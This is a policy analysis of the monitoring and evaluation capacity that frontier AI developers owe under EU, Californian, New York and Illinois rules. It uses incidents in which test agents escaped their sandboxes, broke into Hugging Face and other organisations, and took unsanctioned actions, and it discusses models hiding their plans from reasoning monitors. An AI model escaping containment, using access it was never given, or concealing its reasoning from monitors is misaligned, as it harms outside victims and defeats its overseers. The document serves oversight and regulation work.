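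OpenAI's conditions address part of the danger that companies will use each other as excuses. A public announcement gives outsiders a chance to object. But safeguards can be more protective than a rival's and still be poor if the rival has almost none. If every careful developer relaxed its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, the least careful would set the standard for the industry. An outside check on the comparison would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, could perform this check. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that the trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

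A clause like this also doesn't lower the standard of care in court. A safety framework is the company's own document, and Hand wrote that even a whole industry "never may set its own tests". A developer that relaxed its filters would still have to persuade a court that doing so was reasonable. The EU's Code of Practice instead lets a developer do less work on a model if it can show that the model is similarly safe to one already assessed.

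### Whether capacity duties entrench the leaders

Rules based on what the leading developer does can benefit that developer. A company that already has hundreds of safety staff loses little if the law requires its competitors to do the same, and some of them may leave the market as a result. Williams and colleagues note the concern that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately and hold back innovation. Fewer developers would also mean fewer independent attempts to find better safety methods.

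Shared evaluators can reduce this burden, because small companies don't each have to design their own tests when a public body builds them. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined Kimi K3, and NIST published detailed results showing how far the model got at each stage of developing an attack. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. But they could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, which left them less certain of its abilities.

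Companies can also pool tools, and rich ones can lend them, as OpenAI did to the three investigators. That arrangement reduced the investigators' independence, since OpenAI agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. If large developers lent computing power to small ones or to evaluators, it would be better for a regulator or an independent fund to decide who gets it.

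Legislators can also exempt companies below some threshold. A threshold based on revenue is easy to apply, but it would miss a poor company with a dangerous model. A threshold that exempts any model some distance behind the leader, as Moonshot's rule of not extending the frontier does, permits increasingly dangerous releases as the leaders improve. A threshold fixed to a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended software without human help, would cover more companies each year as that ability spread. This would burden those companies, but they would also pose a danger that only the leaders posed before.

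The entrenchment objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires every company to match the leader's staff or budget, but much weaker against one that requires protection in proportion to the danger and lets a small company get it from a shared evaluator, a contractor or a safer form of release. Some companies would still be unable to afford to develop frontier models, which is justified when the alternative is an unmonitored model that can shut down hospitals.

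### Choosing a comparator

Someone who wants to judge a developer by another actor's conduct can check four things, in this order.

1. **Risk.** Could the other actor's model or agents have done similar harm, given the safeguards around them?
2. **Access.** Could the other actor see the same records and exercise the same control? A difference doesn't count in the developer's favour if the developer caused it by neglect, as with the broken radios.
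3. **Time.** What did each of them know, and what tools existed, when they had to decide?
4. **Resources.** Did one have more money, staff or computing power, and would that have changed what it could do?

Resources come last because differences in wealth are easy to see but often explain little. The METR and Redwood investigators were far poorer than OpenAI, but it mattered more that they knew about the attack before they started.

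For OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, the best comparison may be with OpenAI itself, which was already monitoring the reasoning of the coding agents that helped its staff. The same company ran both sets of agents in the same month, so access, time and resources were roughly equal. OpenAI could reply that the risk was different, because its coding agents worked on real company systems while the test agents were in sealed sandboxes. That reply would have been fair in April but was weak by July 7, two days after OpenAI's responders discovered that test agents had taken control of an internal server.

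## What AI statutes and codes now require

A statute can penalise a developer for failing to test or monitor its models even if no one has been hurt, which negligence law cannot do. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose such duties on frontier developers. Only the EU's rules specify in any detail what capacity a developer must have, while the three American laws mostly hold developers to their own written promises.

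### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a model on the EU market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to METR, the Act generally covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

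Article 55 doesn't specify how many people or chips this work takes. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) supplies the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. A provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

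### What resources the Code requires

Measure 8.2 of the Code requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage systemic risks. These resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, without reference to what the company can afford.

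The Code also suggests how to divide responsibility for those risks. The executives who run research and products should manage the risks their work creates, while a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well they do it. Otherwise, a head of product who wants to release a model might also decide whether its tests were good enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these provisions and recommends what providers should do first. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and covers resources in less depth.

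Appendix 3.4 has more specific terms for evaluation teams. Their members might have a doctorate or equivalent research experience, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in a relevant field for three years. Teams need deep access to the model and enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. They also need engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Without engineers, a team could conclude that an agent lacks hacking skill when it failed the test because one of its tools crashed.

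The recommended twenty business days cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. The Code gives this period as an example that suits most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A team with a new method might need longer.

Some of the Code's demands depend on the resources of likely attackers. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. To protect models against theft, a signatory must plan for attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This is a sensible way to set a minimum because developers face the same thieves regardless of their own resources.

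Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access, time and resources. A company that can't find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call that stayed open for twenty business days. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could exploit it by offering unattractive terms and then reporting that nobody applied.

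### How the Code requires developers to use them

The Code calls for testing throughout a model's life. A signatory runs lighter tests at set points, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power, and carries out a full risk assessment before release. It must repeat the full assessment if something undermines its reasons for thinking the model is safe, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

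After release, the signatory must keep gathering information about what the model can do and how it affects people. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and keeping logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory with its own chatbot must monitor the model there too. Every signatory must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the agreed rules, the signatory can't retaliate against them or, normally, delay publication of their findings by more than thirty business days.

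Under Measure 4.2, the most important provision on diligent use, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and reassess the risks. A signatory that ran excellent tests but ignored the results would therefore breach the Code. The Code also requires a security team that watches for alerts and handles breaches "in a timely and effective manner".

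Each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. It must justify them, leave a safety margin for weak tests or failed safeguards, and in most cases define measurable levels of risk. The AI Office can see the full document containing the criteria. A cautious company and a bold one could still reach different decisions about the same model, and to challenge the bold company's decision, the Office would have to show that its reasoning was inadequate.

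The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. Counting from awareness gives companies with poor monitoring an advantage, because they learn of fewer incidents. The Code reduces that advantage by requiring signatories to search for incidents, including in police reports, news coverage and social media. They must then investigate the causes and report any related patterns they detected, such as a series of near misses.

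### Relief for safer models and smaller companies

Under the Code's proportionality principle, scrutiny of a model should match its systemic risks. The main practical result is lighter requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose a company fully assessed a model in the spring and releases a smaller version in the autumn. The new model qualifies if its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the old one's, apart from negligible differences, and the company knows of no reason to expect more danger. The company then doesn't need external evaluators for the new model and can update its report to the AI Office less often. If the older model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another suitable comparison or do the work it skipped.

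This relief probably helps established companies most. To compare its model with a reference model, a company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows this about its own earlier models. A start-up releasing its first model has no earlier model, and it can't inspect a rival's closed one.

Small companies can give less detail in their reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", and they can make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for support or resources for external evaluation. But they still have to evaluate their models and may not proceed if the risks are unacceptable, so size mostly affects the paperwork, as with the UN principle on human rights.

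The methods are harder to scale down. The Code often requires "at least the state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the industry's best practice. A company can use a less advanced method only if it is enough to rule out the systemic risk conclusively. This is stricter than American negligence law, where even a court that rejects industry custom requires only reasonable care. Samwald and colleagues recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure, which may be the only way some small developers can meet the standard.

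Developers don't have to apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover increasingly capable models.

### European enforcement

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could not enforce the rules at first, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

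The Commission can now investigate providers, order them to correct problems and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with €100 million.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can test models itself. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and the computers that run it, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what its testers are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. It has five years from the end of a violation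 to impose a fine, though any investigative step it takes interrupts that period.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the requests included a question about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

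OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's concerned the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's concerned a Claude model that had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

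Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the Act.

The AI Office is also short of capacity. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would fit the Code's principle of matching scrutiny to risk.

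### Models used only inside a company

The two cases could depend on whether the Act covers testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says an internal research model that was never on the market mainly drove the intrusion. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped test agent into service.

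A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's reading would at least let the Commission respond to an escape, but it fits badly with the purpose of preventing one. Suppose two laboratories run the same dangerous test with the same poor monitoring, and agents happen to escape from only one. On the official's reading, the Commission could act only against that laboratory, although both were equally careless.

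The Code seems to go further than this, since Samwald and colleagues expect providers to manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. But the Code exists to help companies show that they comply with the Act, so it can't easily extend the Act to models that Parliament left out. The Commission may have a simpler argument for part of the OpenAI case. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent behind the intrusion. If the other model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have owed the usual duties for it.

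### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary assessing the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. An agent wiping one hospital's records would probably not meet that threshold.

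Most of the statute's duties apply only to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish a framework that describes, among other subjects, how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Developers that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

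SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It sets no minimum for staff, computing power or evaluators' access, so a developer that promises less in its framework needs less capacity. If a developer promises that specialists will test every new model for bioweapons skills, it needs those specialists and has to let them do the tests.

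SB 53 normally gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls. As in Europe, the deadline starts to run only when the developer notices the incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's Act that identified further gaps, including no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. OpenAI's agents tried to get out of their test environment several times before they attacked Hugging Face, so a regulator might learn most from those small incidents.

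### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same companies and risks as SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks, and its usual deadline for incident reports is 72 hours rather than SB 53's fifteen days. To meet that deadline, a company needs somebody available to investigate at weekends, so even a reporting rule can force it to build some capacity.

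Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, also with a 72-hour deadline, but its requirements for frameworks and audits start a year later. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. Its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

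The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, explains any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within thirty days. METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe.

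A procedural audit can still reveal that a developer isn't using its monitoring capacity diligently. If the developer's framework says that a trained reviewer will read every severe alert within an hour, the auditor can compare the alert logs with the staff rota. But the auditor has little to check if the developer has committed only to review alerts "as appropriate".

### Whether binding frameworks reward modest promises

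A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to review every severe alert within thirty minutes, and in a year it is late for five of 200. If each late review counted as a violation, it could face fines of up to $5 million under SB 53. A competitor promises to review alerts "in a reasonable time" and usually takes two days. It is less careful, but a prosecutor would find it harder to prove a violation.

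The small size of the fines limits this effect. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that makes $20 billion. Few companies would weaken a useful safety policy to avoid such a small sum, but fines this small also do little to make companies keep ambitious promises. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably matter more, and they too can make a company's lawyers prefer vague language.

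The statutes also limit how little a company can promise, because its framework must address every subject on the statutory list, including risk assessment and security. SB 53 penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that describes a weak system in impressive language risks a penalty. Since the framework is public, customers, insurers and employees can compare it with other companies' frameworks.

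For developers that also sell in Europe, the EU's rules are probably the strongest deterrent to writing a weak framework. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, and the AI Office can object to one that is merely easy to follow. A company could write an ambitious framework for the EU and a modest one for California, but it would have trouble explaining the difference to a jury after an accident. Negligence law is another deterrent, because a developer that followed a weak framework may still have fallen below the standard of care.

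These statutes and codes do not guarantee that a developer will have enough evaluation and monitoring capacity if it stays out of the European market and makes deliberately vague promises. A legislature could address this by requiring a few basics, such as logs and a working monitor, while leaving companies free to promise more.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could still override the three state statutes. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself; that would take an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In late July 2026, METR still listed SB 53 as in effect and the other two as due to take effect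 in January 2027.

The consequences of pre-emption would depend on its wording. Congress might replace the state duties with federal ones or remove them. If it removed only the statutes on frontier AI, injured people could still sue for negligence. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act. Some of what they built to comply would protect Americans too, since a company that has tested a model for the AI Office knows the results wherever it sells the model.

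### Countries that build their own capacity

Most other countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, although Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample.

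Many of these governments instead build public capacity to examine models. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

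### Testing the thresholds

The table compares the instruments on capacity, diligent use and what the duties depend on.

| Instrument | Must a developer build capacity? | Must it use that capacity diligently? | What do the duties depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | By implication, since it must evaluate models and report incidents | Yes, it must assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk, with training compute as the usual starting point |
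| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, including staff, money, information and compute | Yes, and it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Risk, with less paperwork for small companies |
| California SB 53 | Mostly only what its own framework calls for | It must follow its framework and report incidents | Compute, and for most duties revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, with faster incident reports | As in California |
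| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, with frameworks from 2028) | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports and a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California |

Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a small model that summarises emails. That is below every threshold, so none of these laws would normally require the company to evaluate the model for catastrophic risks, despite its wealth. This is the right result, because the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

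If the same company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model that turned out to be no more capable, it would have to comply with all of them. In Europe, it could ask the AI Office for an exemption or show that the model was no more dangerous than one it had already assessed. The American laws would apply in full, though complying wouldn't cost such a rich company much.

Suppose a start-up with $30 million in revenue uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that specialises in hacking and could shut down hospitals. The AI Act would normally cover this model once it was on the EU market, and the start-up's size would reduce its paperwork but little else. None of the American statutes would cover the model, because it falls below their compute threshold. If the start-up had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California would require it to report incidents and protect whistleblowers but not to write a framework.

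The revenue threshold also lags behind a company's growth. If the start-up earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027, it would not count as a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028, when millions of people might already have been using its model for a year.

Compute is a better guide than revenue to what a developer can afford, because it tracks the cost of training. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, so some companies that the EU covers could have trouble paying for a full evaluation team.

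Compute is a poorer measure of danger than test results. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute, and a model trained mostly on security problems may be better at hacking than a larger general one. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas it can't know what a model can do until somebody has tested it. So it makes sense to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what else they must do. The EU's rules come closer to this than the American ones, partly because the AI Office can apply the same obligations to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

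## How to tell whether a developer has met the obligation

Once a regulator knows which developers have to monitor their models, it must still find out whether they are doing it well. Money and staff are easiest to count. How well a developer uses them is harder to measure, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### Spending and staff

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on major AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A fixed share is simple, and the amount rises as companies spend more on building powerful models. But the share doesn't depend on the risk. A company with a $900 million budget would owe $300 million whether it was training a hacking agent or a model that summarises emails.

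Companies can also choose what to count as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also easier to sell. If a company with a $900 million budget spends $100 million on testing and monitoring and $200 million on this kind of training, it can report that 11% of its budget goes to safety, or 33% if it counts the training.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a similar promise, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for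 chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute tripled every year, 20% of its 2023 total would be less than 1% of its 2026 total.

Developers still disclose very little about these inputs. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine companies roughly how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, which was "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic named four teams "and more", which leaves it unclear whether either company has fifty people working on safety or five hundred.

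OpenAI also told the institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. That commitment may do a lot of good, but it doesn't show how many people are available overnight to stop one of OpenAI's own agents.

Figures on staff and spending are more useful for proving that a developer has too little capacity than for proving that it has enough. A company can't respond to alerts at night if no reviewers are on duty then, however good its monitor is, but having forty reviewers on duty doesn't ensure that it will act on any of the alerts.

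### The AI Safety Index

The index covers much more than inputs. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, benchmark results, news reports and the survey. Not every expert graded every domain, and each chose how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the domains. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, including how they monitor models used internally.

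| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

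Averaging lets a company make up for a dangerous weakness with an unrelated strength. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information and its D+ for existential safety average to a C+, but sharing information doesn't stop an agent from escaping. A low grade may also reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell the two apart, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

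The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. OpenAI may have deserved that ranking, but the range of tests didn't help its staff recognise what the June 27 alert meant. The reviewers did notice a related weakness. Outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's model only after many of the company's teams were already using it.

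The index is a reasonable guide to which companies have published serious plans and tests, but it can't show whether anyone acts on an alert.

### Measuring use

Regulators could start by checking what share of its workloads a developer monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outsiders check six claims, the first of which is that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers.

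A high share of monitored agents can mislead if the developer chooses which ones to leave out. It could monitor 95% of its agents and leave out the 5% that attack software. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments", but that description didn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were taking research tests. Regulators should therefore ask for separate coverage figures for the riskiest work, and compare the developer's list of workloads with its records of who used its chips.

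The time from alert to decision is easy to obtain from logs, and OpenAI's 30-minute goal offers a benchmark. A regulator also needs to see the slowest cases, because if staff settle 99 alerts in ten minutes each and leave the hundredth for two days, the median is still ten minutes. Staff can also improve the figure by dismissing alerts unread. The regulator needs the time since the misconduct began as well, because the time from alert to decision excludes any delay before the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI's responders acted within hours of the July 19 alert, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face at least six days earlier.

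Drills can test detection and response together. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fake transcripts to test their monitors. A drill would also test whether reviewers stop the agent in time when they don't know the incident was planted.

The drill has to include enough fake incidents that a team is unlikely to catch them all by luck. A team that catches only 86% of fakes on average would still catch all of them in a drill of 20 about one time in twenty. In a drill of 300, a team would have to catch 99% on average to have the same chance of a perfect score. Even then, the fakes may be easier to spot than real misconduct, so it is better if outsiders write them.

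In a Future of Life Institute survey, Z.ai reported running at least one full emergency drill in the past year and ticked every other emergency measure on the list. It still got an F for risk assessment. The institute asked whether companies had held a drill, but not how well their staff did. OpenAI didn't mention a drill but cited a real incident from 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

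Records of overruled warnings are probably the best evidence of what managers do with bad news. The number alone means little, because a company with no overruled warnings may have managers who always listen or staff who have given up objecting. It is worrying if managers overruled all twenty requests to pause a test last year, even if nothing went wrong, but probably not if they overruled three and wrote down good reasons.

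Regulators can compare these records with what employees say in confidence, but that depends on employees feeling safe to speak. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. Even the best policies in the index scored at or near zero on some criteria for handling reports, such as investigation standards.

### A well-funded developer with poor results

Suppose two developers run equally dangerous hacking tests. Developer A requires a senior executive to approve every pause, while developer B lets the reviewer on duty stop a test.

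| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research budget spent on safety | 33% | 10% |
| Safety staff | 400 | 30 |
| Share of hacking tests monitored | 60% | 90% |
| Share of planted incidents that the monitor flags | 90% | 70% |
| Share of flagged incidents that staff stop in time | 20% | 80% |
| Share of all incidents stopped in time | 11% | 50% |

The last row is the product of the three above it, which assumes that incidents are as common in monitored tests as in unmonitored ones. Developer A meets the spending target that Bengio and Hinton proposed and has the better monitor, but would stop only about one incident in nine.

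Spending more on the monitor would barely help developer A. Even if the monitor flagged every incident in the tests it covered, A would stop 12% of all incidents. Letting reviewers stop tests themselves might cost almost nothing, and A would stop 43% if its reviewers did so as quickly as B's.

Developer B may not be doing enough either. It misses half of all incidents, which would be far too many if its agents could shut down hospitals.

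### Why a good result goes out of date

A developer can do well on all of these measures in January and be inadequate by June, even without cutting its budget, because its models have changed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had expected, based on the institute's tests of frontier models before their release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight was likely to change.

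AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitors typically read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. If the reasoning becomes less informative, monitors have less evidence to work with. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted incidents with a developer's spring model but only 70% with its autumn model. The developer now misses three times as many incidents, even though its staff and software are the same. Each drill result should therefore include the model and the date, and the developer should repeat the drill before giving a new model dangerous work.

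Developers are partly responsible for how easy their models are to monitor. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to hide its plans instead of changing them. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models to a limited extent during training. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

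Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in AI's capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. If they are right, a developer that deliberately trains its agents in a way that makes them harder to read can't use that difficulty to excuse its poor monitoring.

### What disclosure can prove

Most of these measures depend on records that only the developer has. A legislature can require the developer to publish some of those records, which takes little effort and may improve its behaviour. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told California's working group on frontier AI in 2025 that developers would be more reluctant to skip important tests if they had to admit it publicly.

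But CDT also warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that don't make them accountable. A "medium" risk rating is of little use by itself. Even honest companies run flawed tests, so independent experts need enough detail to criticise and repeat them. Reports that come out only with major releases can miss a series of small updates that together change a model considerably, so CDT suggested reports at regular intervals as well.

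Some details that would help a regulator would be dangerous to publish. A list of the tests that a developer doesn't monitor, for example, would also help a thief or an agent that reads the web. The developer should give these details to the regulator in confidence.

The First Amendment also limits what a state can make a company say, and CDT noted that disclosure rules may have to satisfy it.

### What independent reviewers can prove

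Reviewers inside the company can check whether its disclosures are true. Lange wants them to examine developers' claims that monitoring is impossible or too expensive, and Illinois's yearly audits will check whether developers follow their own procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further and embedding outside evaluators in the company. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, which is too late to have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it began much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behaviour.

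OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

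Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

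Restricted access is less misleading if readers know about it. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can discount a favourable finding if the reviewers never saw the relevant logs. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these reviews may achieve little if the reviewers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

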